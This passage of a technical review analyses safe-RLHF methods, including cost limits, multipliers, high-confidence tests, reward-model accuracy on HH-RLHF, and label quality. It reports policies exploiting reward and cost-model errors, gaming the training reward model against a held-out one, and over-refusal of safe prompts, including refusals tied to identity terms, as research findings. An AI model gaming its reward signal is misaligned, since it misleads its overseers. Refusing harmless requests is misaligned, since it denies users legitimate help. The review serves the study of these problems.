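The reward r − λc penalises each harmful answer individually, but λ depends on the average cost, so safe answers can still compensate for harmful ones. If the model meets the limit without any penalty, the best λ is zero, and then nothing penalises the answer with a cost of +5. Peng and colleagues started one experiment from such a model, whose average cost was under the limit even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe.

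The scale of the cost score makes the problem worse. Under Safe RLHF's loss, a cost of −5 means a 0.7% chance that an annotator would label the answer unsafe, and a cost of −10 a 0.005% chance. People would hardly notice this difference, but moving one of the two answers from −5 to −10 lowers their average cost by 2.5. A cost model that assigns very low costs to harmless answers therefore lets the policy give more harmful ones while keeping its average cost within the limit.

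The remedy in Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) is to count only positive costs. The objective becomes

average of r − λ · average of max(c, 0) − KL penalty

In the example, the two costs now count as 0 and 5 and average 2.5, so the very safe answer no longer offsets the harmful one. An average of numbers that are never negative is zero only if every number is zero, so limiting this average to zero requires every answer to have a cost of zero or less. If this average is 0.1 instead, at most 2% of answers can have a cost of 5 or more, a guarantee that a plain average of 0.1 does not provide.

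In each training step, RePO treats an answer as unsafe if its cost is above zero. Every answer affects the policy through its helpfulness, and unsafe answers also incur a penalty weighted by λ. This weight then grows in proportion to the average positive cost. Because that average cannot be negative, λ never falls, which is why Peng and colleagues describe it as a growing penalty and not a Lagrange multiplier.

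The proof that the new objective is equivalent to a limit on every answer assumes that λ can grow without bound. In practice, the researchers cap λ to keep training stable. With the cap, the exponential formula applies again, with max(c, 0) in place of c, and some harmful answers remain.

### A multiplier is a fixed weight in the end

Safe RLHF raises and lowers λ during training, which sounds more flexible than a constant weight. At the optimum the difference disappears.

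Chittepu and colleagues define g(λ) as the best achievable value of the penalised objective at a given λ, plus λ times the cost limit. This function is convex (bowl-shaped), and its slope at λ is the limit minus the average cost of the best policy for that λ. At the bottom of the bowl the slope is zero, so the average cost equals the limit. If at least one policy has an average cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition), the best policy for the λ at the bottom solves the constrained problem.

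Fixed weighting would produce the same policy if ν were set to the best λ. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the best λ was 0.6, so a developer who had set ν to 0.6 at the outset would have been aiming at the same policy. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) uses this equivalence by first computing the best multiplier and then running ordinary training with that value held constant.

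An adjustable weight mainly saves the developer from having to guess the weight, λ, and to guess again after retraining either model. Guessing can be hard because the same increase in λ may change one policy much more than another. As λ increases, the average cost falls at a rate equal to the variance of the costs divided by β. In the example with two answers, that rate is 4.5 when both are equally likely but only about 0.3 once the probability of the harmful one has fallen to 1.8%.

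An adjustable weight may also help before training reaches the optimum. Dai and colleagues argue that it responds quickly when the policy becomes more harmful, so training does not overemphasise one aim for long. This is plausible, since real runs stop before the optimum and the course of training can affect the final policy. But only experiments can settle the question, such as Dai and colleagues' own comparison with fixed weights.

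In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) object that the usual guarantee for multiplier methods concerns the average over all training steps. A run could meet a limit of zero on average by alternating between policies with average costs of +1 and −1, but the developer releases only the last policy, which may be the one that exceeds the limit. Averaging a large model's parameters over the whole run is impractical.

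An adjustable weight can't reach a better optimum than the best fixed weight, though reinforcement learning in general has exceptions. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple problem in which no weighted sum of rewards produces the best policy. Ties can cause this. In the earlier example of one risky prompt, full compliance and the partial answer tied at λ = 0.375, so the combined reward didn't favor complying one time in eight over any other proportion. The paper solves the general problem by giving the policy the current multiplier as an input and updating that multiplier while the policy runs. For language models, the KL penalty already breaks such ties because it leaves exactly one best policy for each λ.

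A single multiplier also applies the same weight to every prompt. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about control problems such as driving, where enforcing a limit at every state would in theory require a separate multiplier for each one. A language model's prompt is similar to a state in these problems. The table uses invented scores for three prompts, each with two answers that are equally likely at the start. β is 0.5 throughout.

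| Prompt | Riskier answer's lead in reward | Its lead in cost | Its probability at λ = 1 | At λ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous | 1 | 3 | 1.8% | 0.005% |
| Dangerous, with a very helpful harmful answer | 4 | 3 | 88% | 1.8% |
| Harmless, with a full answer that the cost model slightly distrusts | 1.5 | 1 | 73% | 27% |

At λ = 1, the model almost always gives a harmful answer to the second prompt. Doubling λ fixes this, but the model then withholds the full answer to the harmless prompt about three times in four. Using a weight of 2 for the dangerous prompts and 1 for the harmless one would avoid both problems, which no method of adjusting a single weight during training can do.

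### A test before release

Even the limit on average cost may not hold for the finished model, because training estimates the average from small batches of answers. High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF) addresses this by dividing the prompts into two sets, one for training and one for a final test. During training, Chittepu and colleagues replace the limit on the average with a more pessimistic one:

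average cost + K · standard deviation of cost ≤ limit

K depends on the batch size, the size of the test set and the confidence the developer asks for. The extra term is there partly because a policy checked thousands of times against the same data during training will look safer on that data than it is.

The finished policy then answers the held-out prompts. A standard statistical method, the t-test, uses the costs of these answers to calculate an upper bound on the true average cost. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can use an earlier model instead. By the theorem, the chance of returning a policy whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most δ, for example 10%.

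This guarantee does not depend on how well the training worked, but it applies only to the average. A model like the one in RePO's example, which scores −10 on half of its prompts and +5 on the other half, would comfortably pass a limit of zero. With 4,000 held-out prompts and δ = 10%, its upper bound is about −2.35. The pessimistic limit in training would probably have caught this model, because with batches of 64 prompts and the constants that Chittepu and colleagues chose, K is about 0.7 and the left-hand side is about 2.7. So HC-RLHF may well reduce safety compensation in practice, although its theorem doesn't guarantee this.

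The theorem also requires the test's averages to follow a normal distribution, which is reasonable for large samples. Prompts after release must come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to evade detection and that rare harmful prompts may become common. The developer must also accept the first result, because if ten unsafe candidates each have a 10% chance of passing an independent test, the chance that at least one passes is 65%. Since "No Solution Found" counts as safe, an algorithm that never returned a model would satisfy the theorem.

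A more basic problem is that the guaranteed limit, an average cost below zero, has no fixed meaning in terms of safe and unsafe answers. Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model on rankings alone, without the safe-or-unsafe labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF.

### A fixed penalty

Pandit and colleagues drop the adjustable multiplier. Their method, Certifiable Safe RLHF, maximises

average of r − λ · max(average cost − limit, 0)

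with a constant λ. The penalty is zero while the policy respects the limit, and applies at full strength as soon as it does not. This looks like RePO's objective, but RePO discards negative costs answer by answer, whereas here the averaging comes first. The model in RePO's example would pay no penalty at all. Pandit and colleagues say openly that they enforce safety on average, because a limit on each answer would make training brittle. Their cost model does restrict compensation somewhat, since it is a classifier whose scores run from 0 to 1 and a very safe answer can't score below 0. Even so, one answer at 0.02 and another at 0.96 would together satisfy a limit of 0.5.

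The theorem states that if all rewards lie within R_max of zero and λ is at least R_max / ε, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε. The proof is by contradiction. A policy that exceeded the limit by more than ε would incur a penalty greater than R_max, making its total negative, while a policy within the limit has a total of at least zero. That lower bound of zero holds only if rewards are never negative, but the theorem allows negative rewards. Doubling the required λ fixes the proof. The theorem also omits the KL penalty used in training, and accounting for it raises the required λ further.

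With rewards up to 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, λ would have to be at least 100. In Pandit and colleagues' tests, λ = 30 already pushed many responses into the low-reward region, and they chose a moderate λ by trial. The certificate in the method's name therefore does not apply to the model they trained. According to the general theory of such penalties, a smaller λ may still be enough. Under the conditions of the LARA proof, any λ above the best multiplier gives a policy that satisfies the limit exactly, and that multiplier may be small. But the developer then needs to know roughly what the best multiplier is, which is the problem adjustable weights were meant to solve.

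Pandit and colleagues also claim that Safe RLHF's loss can give a safe answer a cost above zero, which marks it as unsafe. In their example, a prompt has about five answers and therefore ten comparisons. These outweigh the five safety labels and move a slightly less safe answer to a cost of +0.1. However, the example counts each label once, while the loss that Dai and colleagues published counts both answers' labels again in every comparison. With that correction, the same calculation gives the answer a cost of −0.45, which marks it as safe.

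### Comparing whole distributions

A developer could look at the full distribution of costs instead of the average. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called RAD that compares the policy's costs with those of a reference policy, usually the SFT model. If each policy's costs are sorted from lowest to highest, and the new policy's cost is no higher than the reference policy's at every position, then the new policy is at least as safe across the whole distribution, including among the worst answers. Statisticians call this relation first-order stochastic dominance.

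RAD compares two policies, so it doesn't need the zero point that HC-RLHF lacks. But this also makes its guarantee relative, which means a policy can be safer than an unsafe SFT model and still be unsafe.

The condition that RAD enforces is also looser than dominance. It requires the average improvement over the whole list to reach a set amount, but counts places where the new policy is worse as zero. Suppose the reference policy's four costs are −4, −1, 2 and 5. Policy A's costs are −6, −3, 0 and 4, each lower than the reference policy's, and its average improvement is 1.75. Policy B's costs are −12, −3, 1 and 6. Its worst answer is worse than the reference policy's, but its average improvement is 2.75 because of the −12. If the required average is 2.5, B passes and A fails.

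Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee of lower risk holds in full only when no position in the list gets worse. They observed, but did not prove, that such reversals typically shrink towards zero as training converges. Developers can also give more weight to the worst answers. If only the worst quarter counts, A improves by 1 and B not at all, so requiring an improvement of 0.5 now gives the right result. This weighting corresponds to a measure from finance called conditional value at risk, the average loss across the worst share of outcomes.

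Even full dominance compares scores pooled across all prompts. If the reference policy scores 5 on one prompt and −5 on another, a new policy that swaps the two scores has the same distribution but is much more dangerous for users who send the second prompt.

### The cost model's score and actual harm

HC-RLHF, Certifiable Safe RLHF and RAD all take the cost model's scores on a sample of prompts as given, so their theorems give guarantees about those scores and not about actual harm to people. If the cost model fails to recognise a type of dangerous answer, adding test prompts makes the t-test more precise but doesn't correct the error.

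Training also favors answers whose cost the model underestimates. By the exponential formula, underestimating an answer's cost by 1 point gives that answer e^(λ/β) times the weight it should have, or 7.4 times at λ = 1 and β = 0.5. In the first example, if the cost model missed the 3-point difference completely, the harmful answer would have a probability of 88%, the same as with no cost model.

Some of the theory allows for errors in the reward and safety models. Pandit and colleagues analyse a system that draws several answers and favours those with the best combined score. They assume that each model's squared error is small on average over the reference policy's answers. If the system always picks the top-scoring answer, their bound gets worse as the number of candidates grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer that the models misjudge. The assumption also concerns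 typical answers from the reference policy, while an attacker looks for unusual ones. *One-Shot Safety Alignment* lists robustness to imperfect reward and safety models as future work.

### What one reward model learns from two criteria

The discussion so far assumes the developer has two scores to combine. If the developer instead trains one reward model on all the comparisons, the training method determines the trade-off by a rule that nobody chose.

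Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when labels depend on what they call "hidden context", Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, which is also used as a voting rule. Hidden context is anything that influences a label but that the reward model cannot observe, such as who the rater was or whether the rater was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison with the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of answers equally likely to come up, and a reward model flexible enough to fit the data.

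Take a dangerous request with three possible answers, and suppose that 60% of comparisons use helpfulness and 40% use harmlessness. The values are invented.

| Answer | Value for helpfulness | Value for harmlessness | Weighted average value | Borda count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full instructions | 1 | −10 | −3.4 | 0.6 |
| Partial answer | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.4 |

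The reward model ranks the full instructions first, even though they are by far the worst answer on average, because they win every helpfulness comparison and those comparisons make up the larger share. If the shares were reversed, the model would rank the refusal first. The partial answer has the highest average value with either split, but it doesn't rank first in either case.

No better method of fitting the same data would solve this. If the −10 were −0.2, the full instructions would have the highest average value, 0.52, but every comparison would come out the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm can always recover the average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because comparisons show only which answer is more harmful, not how much more.

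Not all disagreement does this damage. If hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, the paper shows that the reward model still ranks answers by their average value. Careless mistakes by raters may fit this description, but a switch from judging helpfulness to judging harmlessness doesn't, because it changes the value of dangerous answers far more than that of ordinary ones.

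Real datasets are less extreme than the example. Bai and colleagues collected Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons on different kinds of prompts, so a reward model can often infer the criterion from the prompt. It is most likely to get this wrong when a harmful request looks like an ordinary one, which is how many jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training) work.

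Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on the helpfulness half of Anthropic's data, one on the harmlessness half and one on both. They then had each model score pairs of replies to the same jailbreak prompt, one safe and one harmful. The helpfulness model scored the harmful reply higher in 52.4% of pairs, the combined model in 25.1% and the harmlessness model in 3.7%. On ordinary requests, however, the harmlessness model scored the more helpful reply higher only 49.5% of the time, which is about chance, compared with 68.2% for the combined model. These results support the theory's account of why a combined model fails, but the researchers did not test a weighted sum of the two separate models or train a policy on any of the reward models.

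Their own remedy keeps a single model but has it predict a range of scores for each answer. The range is wide where raters used conflicting criteria. Judging answers by the bottom 1% of the range penalises those that are very good by one standard and very bad by another. The better of the two versions they tried preferred the harmful answer in 13.4% of pairs and was 66.2% accurate on helpfulness. Unlike Safe RLHF, this method doesn't need a record of which criterion a rater applied.

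Separate labels remove this conflict and let the developer choose explicitly how much helpfulness to trade for harmlessness. They do not determine the right trade-off, since each model still learns from comparisons, and disagreement among raters about what counts as harmful remains a hidden context in the cost model. Using one version of their method, Siththaranjan and colleagues estimated that the answers themselves explain 53% of the variation in scores for the combined data and 77% for the harmlessness data alone, which leaves 23% to differences that the labels do not record.

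## Tests of the reward models themselves

Researchers can test a reward model before using it to train a policy. They give it new pairs of answers and count how often it scores the preferred answer higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. In 2022, Bai and colleagues used such tests to see whether one model can learn both helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on 42,000 comparisons each, and varied the share of harmlessness comparisons from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps.

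Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons or only on harmlessness comparisons did far worse than guessing on the other kind. A model that had learned nothing about harmlessness would have been right about half the time, so a score well below that means that training on helpfulness alone had taught the model to usually score the more harmful reply higher.

Mixing the two kinds of data largely removed the problem, and the proportions mattered less in larger models. When Bai and colleagues increased the weight of the harmlessness comparisons tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model but by only 1.5% in the largest. They suggest that a reward model may first identify the kind of conversation and then apply the matching standard, and that large models are better at identifying it. If so, a large combined model might not need a separate safety model, at least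 for prompts that are easy to classify.

### A gap of 1.7 points

Meta's tests of the Llama 2 reward models are the best-known evidence for using two models. Meta tested both models on 1,000 comparisons held out from each batch of annotations and on Anthropic's public data.

| Test comparisons | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta safety, all pairs | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Meta safety, one answer "significantly better" | 94.3% | 89.9% |
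| Meta safety, "negligibly better" or unsure | 55.3% | 54.5% |
| Meta helpfulness, all pairs | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 74.7% | 71.0% |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 55.4% | 72.0% |

Meta's safety and helpfulness reward models each do better on their own criterion, and Meta concluded that training two models makes reward modelling easier. But on Meta's safety comparisons, the safety model is ahead by only 1.7 percentage points, or 17 more correct judgements per 1,000 pairs. On helpfulness, the helpfulness model is ahead by 7 points, and the safety model is only slightly better than guessing.

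The training data probably explains much of this. The helpfulness model was also trained on safety comparisons, which made it close to a combined model, while the safety model was trained on little helpfulness data. To measure the benefit of separation, Meta would have had to compare both models with a single model trained on all the data.

Mistakes matter most when annotators had rated one answer significantly better than the other. On those pairs, the safety model was wrong 5.7% of the time and the helpfulness model 10.1%. On pairs that annotators could hardly tell apart, both models were close to guessing, which lowers their average accuracies and brings them closer together.

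Meta also published examples on which the two models disagree. An explanation of how Ponzi schemes work scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. Meta treats this answer as unsafe, although an encyclopedia would include a similar explanation. The safety score is above the 0.15 threshold in Llama 2's switch, so on an untagged prompt the switch would have used the helpfulness score.

### Fifty-four small reward models

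Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, ran the comparison missing from Meta's table. They trained one reward model on helpfulness comparisons, one on harmlessness comparisons and one on both, all starting from the same language model. They did this with three seeds for each of three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and three sizes of the newer SmolLM2, producing 54 reward models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. All the comparisons came from HH-RLHF, the public version of the data that Bai and colleagues collected.

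The tests came from three public benchmarks: RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. To measure how much mixing hurts performance, Tanwar and Atanasova took the test items that at least one of the two single-aim models got right and calculated the share that the mixed model also got right, which they call "retention". Retention averaged 62% on harmlessness tasks and 57% on helpfulness tasks.

These figures make mixing look worse than it is. The two single-aim models tend to make opposite choices, so on some tests at least one of them is right on almost every pair. A mixed model could match that only by always agreeing with whichever one was right. Retention would be low even if all three models guessed at random. At least one of the first two would be right on 75% of pairs, and the third would retain half of those.

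Accuracy on particular tests is more informative. XSTest, part of RewardBench, contains both unsafe prompts and safe ones that sound alarming. The figures are averages over all six sizes.

| Training data | Scores refusal higher, dangerous requests | Scores refusal higher, unsafe XSTest prompts | Scores answer higher, safe XSTest prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness only | 95.8% | 98.7% | 5.8% |
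| Helpfulness only | 0.2% | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Both | 41.6% | 86.1% | 63.9% |

The harmlessness-only models almost always scored the refusal higher, whether or not the prompt was safe. Averaged over the two halves of XSTest, the harmlessness-only models were right 52% of the time, the helpfulness-only models 51% and the mixed models 75%. Only the mixed models had learned much about which requests to refuse. A developer who trains two separate models still has to get this ability from the rule that combines their scores. Tanwar and Atanasova did not test a weighted sum of the harmlessness-only and helpfulness-only scores.

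However, the mixed models did badly on plainly dangerous requests, scoring refusal higher than compliance in only 41.6% of pairs. The proportions of helpfulness and harmlessness data in training may partly explain this. Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, and found that small models are sensitive to the mixture.

The harmlessness-only models also beat the helpfulness-only ones on some tests of helpfulness. Each pair in the adversarial parts of LLMBar has one answer that follows the user's instruction and one that looks impressive but doesn't follow it. The harmlessness-only models chose correctly in 64% to 74% of these pairs, and the helpfulness-only models in 21% to 41%. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust against deceptive answers. But a bias against elaborate answers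 could also explain the result, since it would help a model on LLMBar and hurt it on AlpacaEval, an ordinary test of helpfulness. On the easy part of AlpacaEval, the harmlessness-only models scored the better answer higher only 18% of the time.

### Shared neurons

Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for a cause inside the models. For each single-aim model, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on data for its own aim. Of all the neurons selected for either the helpfulness or the harmlessness model, about 50% were selected for both, compared with 30% for random selections with the same number of neurons in each layer.

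Setting the shared neurons to zero in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Zeroing the neurons found in only one selection lowered accuracy by about 1 point at most. An overlap of 50% implies that the shared group is about twice as large as either of the others, which explains some of the difference in accuracy loss but probably not a tenfold difference.

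In a further experiment, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from a helpfulness-only or harmlessness-only model into the mixed model and recorded whether accuracy on each task rose or fell. A score of +1 means that copying from either model changed accuracy in the same direction, and −1 means that the two changed it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks the average was −0.5, compared with about +0.4 for randomly chosen neurons, which supports the idea that the two aims compete for the same neurons. On helpfulness tasks the score was −0.04, which indicates almost no conflict. The method also failed to find influential neurons in GPT-2 large, where removing those it selected barely changed accuracy.

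### Do small models represent large ones?

On held-out HH-RLHF comparisons, mixing lowered the smallest SmolLM2 model's accuracy by about 6 points relative to the average of the two single-aim models, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model's by about 1 point. This agrees with Bai and colleagues' results for models of up to 52 billion parameters and suggests that much of the interference comes from limited capacity. Size does not fully explain the losses, since GPT-2 large also lost about 6 points, more than GPT-2 medium.

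The problem persisted in the largest model. Its mixed version scored the refusal of a dangerous request higher in 69% of pairs, while the harmlessness-only version did so in nearly all of them. Mixed training can therefore leave a reward model almost as accurate on comparisons like those it trained on, but much worse on the dangerous requests that a safety score is meant to handle. The 54 models are good evidence that interference can happen. Because current reward models are often far larger than 1.7 billion parameters, they are poor evidence of how large the interference is today.

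Developers can also reduce the conflict through their choice of data. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a paper on an open NVIDIA model, describes data that pairs each harmful prompt with a safe answer and a rejected unsafe one, and each safe prompt with a useful answer and a rejected needless refusal. A reward model can't do well on such data by always favouring refusals. HH-RLHF isn't balanced this way, and its labels have other problems.

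### What the labels record

The quality of the human judgements a reward model learns from limits how good it can be. When researchers at Anthropic labelled about 320 of the HH-RLHF pairs themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. If both groups made mistakes independently and equally often, each would be right about 75% of the time, and a perfect reward model would match the crowdworkers' labels in only about 75% of pairs. Bai and colleagues suspect that this sample was unusually difficult, so the true limit may be higher. Even so, when a reward model scores 70% to 75%, some of its apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

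*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined these disagreements in a popular open reward model with 435 million parameters, comparing versions from before and after it was trained on HH-RLHF. Training raised the model's agreement with the human labels from 57% to 74% of the 160,800 pairs. The trained version still contradicted the labels on 26% of pairs, even though it was tested on the same dataset it had trained on. On 8% of pairs, the earlier version agreed with the label and the trained version did not.

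The researchers then had GPT-4 Turbo label every answer as helpful or not and harmless or not. In 73% of pairs, both answers got the same labels, so its labels didn't favor either one. In the other pairs, its labels matched the human choice 86% of the time when the reward model had been right both before and after training, but only 34% of the time when it had been wrong both times. Many of the reward model's apparent errors may therefore be errors in the human labels, but the study can't rule out that the two language models share a bias.

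Some of the errors come from the reward model itself. Revel and colleagues had another language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. Agreement with the human labels fell by 3 points, and only changes in how positive an answer sounded had a statistically significant effect.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read the preferred answers themselves. They took a random 4,200 of the conversations that crowdworkers had chosen as the more harmless ones and sorted them into three groups:

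- 11.8% were acceptable, because the model declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request.
- 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed, for example by repeating the question or saying that it did not understand.
- 43.7% were harmful, and the crowdworkers had chosen them because the alternative was worse.

The researchers sorted the conversations themselves, with only one of them reading each, so the exact shares are uncertain. The harmful group is also less damaging than it sounds, because a ranking loss depends only on which answer is worse, and these labels may well be correct about that. They become a problem when developers train a model to imitate the preferred answers, which is a common first step before DPO.

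The failed answers are more worrying, because they can train a reward model to treat a failure to understand the prompt as safe. This could be one reason the harmlessness-only models in Tanwar and Atanasova's tests scored poor answers so highly. Some of the supposedly hostile prompts were also innocent, such as one crowdworker's question about what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup.

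Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models with DPO to find out what a language model learns from this data, using either the helpfulness comparisons alone or the full dataset. With the full dataset, refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts rose from about 1% or less to 44–63%, and refusals of safe prompts rose from about 0.1% to 16–34%. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of these refusals may be failures to understand the prompt.

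Refusal rates also varied with the group a prompt mentioned. GPT-2 large refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans but 20% of those that mentioned older people. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness half of the dataset, and the models may have learned to associate them with harm. When the researchers removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, refusals of safe XSTest prompts fell from 34% to 23% in GPT-2 large but did not fall in Pythia. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell in all three models.

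Chehbouni and colleagues argue that some of the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, which the field often treats as inevitable, comes from the HH-RLHF dataset. Bai and colleagues, who collected the data, had warned that their method made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless. Their workers always picked the more harmful reply and continued the conversation from it. The experiments of Bai and colleagues, Tanwar and Atanasova, and Revel and colleagues all rely on HH-RLHF, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had used different data.

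Using language models as judges doesn't solve the labelling problem. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), the correlation between two such judges was 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for harmful compliance in borderline answers. Their labels would be reliable for needless refusals but unreliable for the hardest safety decisions.

Changing the labels alone can alter the trained model. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) used a language model to classify prompts and answers, then converted the classifications into preference labels by fixed rules. In the first version, the model classified each prompt once and used the result for both answers. In the second, it classified the prompt again with each answer, so the same request could count as dangerous beside one answer and harmless beside the other. The researchers ran DPO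 on the same 465 pairs with each set of labels. Models trained on the first set refused 3 percentage points fewer of the harmless prompts than models trained on the second, and the researchers detected no difference on toxic prompts. The comparison was exploratory, but it used five seeds and changed only the labels.

### From accuracy to the trained policy

Meta argued that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model leads directly to a better chat model. The argument is most convincing when accuracy is low. If a reward model scores compliance above refusal in most pairs about dangerous requests, as the mixed models of Tanwar and Atanasova did, a policy trained on it is likely to become more compliant with such requests. High accuracy is weaker evidence of a good chat model, partly because it depends on what the test contains.

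RewardBench's safety section has 740 pairs in the version that Tanwar and Atanasova used. Refusal is the right choice in 490 of them, so a reward model that always scored refusals higher would be right 66% of the time. Across all the pairs, their harmlessness-only models are right about 65% of the time and their mixed models about 63%, but only the mixed models have any success in telling safe XSTest prompts from unsafe ones. The pooled score therefore ranks the two kinds of model in the wrong order for anyone who wants a policy that still answers harmless questions.

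A few researchers have both benchmarked a reward model and used it to train a policy. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 draft 400 safety rules, kept the 100 that overlapped least, and trained a classifier to pick the five most useful for judging each pair of answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the resulting labels, and in January 2025 it led RewardBench's safety ranking, ahead of models many times its size. They then used it to train two small Llama models with PPO and report that both became safer. This is encouraging, but testing whether the ranking predicts a policy's safety would require training policies on many reward models from across the ranking.

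Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gap between two scores, which strongly affects training. Under the exponential formula for the best policy, with β = 0.5, a gap of 0.2 in favour of the safe answer multiplies its odds by 1.5, and a gap of 3 multiplies them by about 400. Both count as one correct judgement in an accuracy test. Tanwar and Atanasova found that even when their mixed models ranked a pair correctly, the scores were closer to zero than those of the single-aim models. A developer could compensate by lowering β if the gaps shrank uniformly, but not if they shrank only on certain kinds of request.

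Finally, the test pairs are fixed, while a policy in training keeps producing new answers and moves towards those that score well. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less accurate when both answers had high scores, as a successful policy's answers do. Unfamiliar text could also mislead them badly. In one pair written by people, the reward models strongly favoured a polished explanation of US elections with false details over a reply that admitted not knowing.

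To measure how much a policy exploits such errors, Bai and colleagues split their data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained a policy on one reward model and used the other only to check its answers. The two models' scores agreed closely for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave the policy higher scores than the other one did. Larger reward models were more robust. Because both halves came from the same crowdworkers, this check can't detect mistakes both reward models share, such as giving a high score to replies based on a misunderstanding of the question.

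## Safety before and after ordinary preference training

In ordinary preference training, the developer fits one reward model to general comparisons, or runs DPO on them, without a separate safety score. Researchers who measured models before and after such training found that some kinds of harm decreased, others increased, and often there was no clear change. The result depends heavily on the base model, the SFT that came first, and what the comparisons covered.

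### Early results at OpenAI and Anthropic

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of unfinished sentences, many of them likely to prompt abusive continuations. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when the researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more toxic output than GPT-3. RLHF had made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones. The SFT model was the least toxic of all, but labellers liked its output least, possibly because it wrote very short or broken continuations. On two tests of social bias, InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3.

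For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers who tried to make chat models misbehave. The targets included plain language models, RLHF models, and models that generated 16 replies and kept the ones a preference model (the paper's term for a reward model) scored as least harmful. After each conversation, the attacker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4, and the preference model scored the chat model's worst reply.

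The preference model's scores showed RLHF models becoming harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, and showed no trend with size for the other kinds of model. The attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend for RLHF models. The preference model's scores are weak evidence here because the RLHF models had trained against that model, and the larger ones against larger versions of it. The human ratings were noisy. When reviewers rated 1,000 of the attacks again, their agreement on which had succeeded was only poor to fair. Choosing among 16 replies worked at least as well as RLHF, though Ganguli and colleagues thought the models using this method were often harmless only because they were evasive.

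### Five kinds of harm at three stages

Li and colleagues ran the most systematic early comparison. They fine-tuned three Pythia models (1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) and Llama-7B on the chosen replies from about 100,000 HH-RLHF comparisons. They then trained each resulting SFT model with PPO and, separately, with DPO. They tested every model before fine-tuning and after each stage.

| Measure | Overall change | Where it arose |
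| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity of continuations | Negligible | Slight rise in SFT, slight fall in PPO or DPO |
| Errors on moral judgement | From 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | Both stages |
| Agreement with stereotypes | Up 150% | Mostly SFT |
| Truthfulness | Down 25% | Mostly SFT |
| Privacy leakage | Up 12% | Mostly PPO or DPO |

The last three figures are relative changes, averaged over the four models and both methods. Agreement with stereotypes, for example, rose from below 0.4 to above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

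The moral judgement and stereotype tests share a weakness. For moral judgement, the researchers described 983 immoral actions and asked the model whether each was wrong, so the right answer was always "yes". For stereotypes, they presented 1,152 prejudiced statements and asked whether the model agreed, so the right answer was always "no". A model that became more inclined to say "yes" would therefore improve on moral judgement and get worse on stereotypes, without any change in what it had learned about either.

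Li and colleagues suspect that the stereotype result arose because the helpfulness comparisons taught the models to agree with users. The same tendency could explain some of the gain on moral judgement. Ruling this out would require a test that includes harmless actions as well as wrong ones.

The privacy test is also narrower than its name suggests. The model receives a list of people's details with an instruction to keep them private, then a request for one of them, such as a phone number. A model that reveals it is following the latest request over an earlier rule. This is a real fault in a customer service bot, but the test doesn't measure whether a model leaks personal data it memorised during pretraining.

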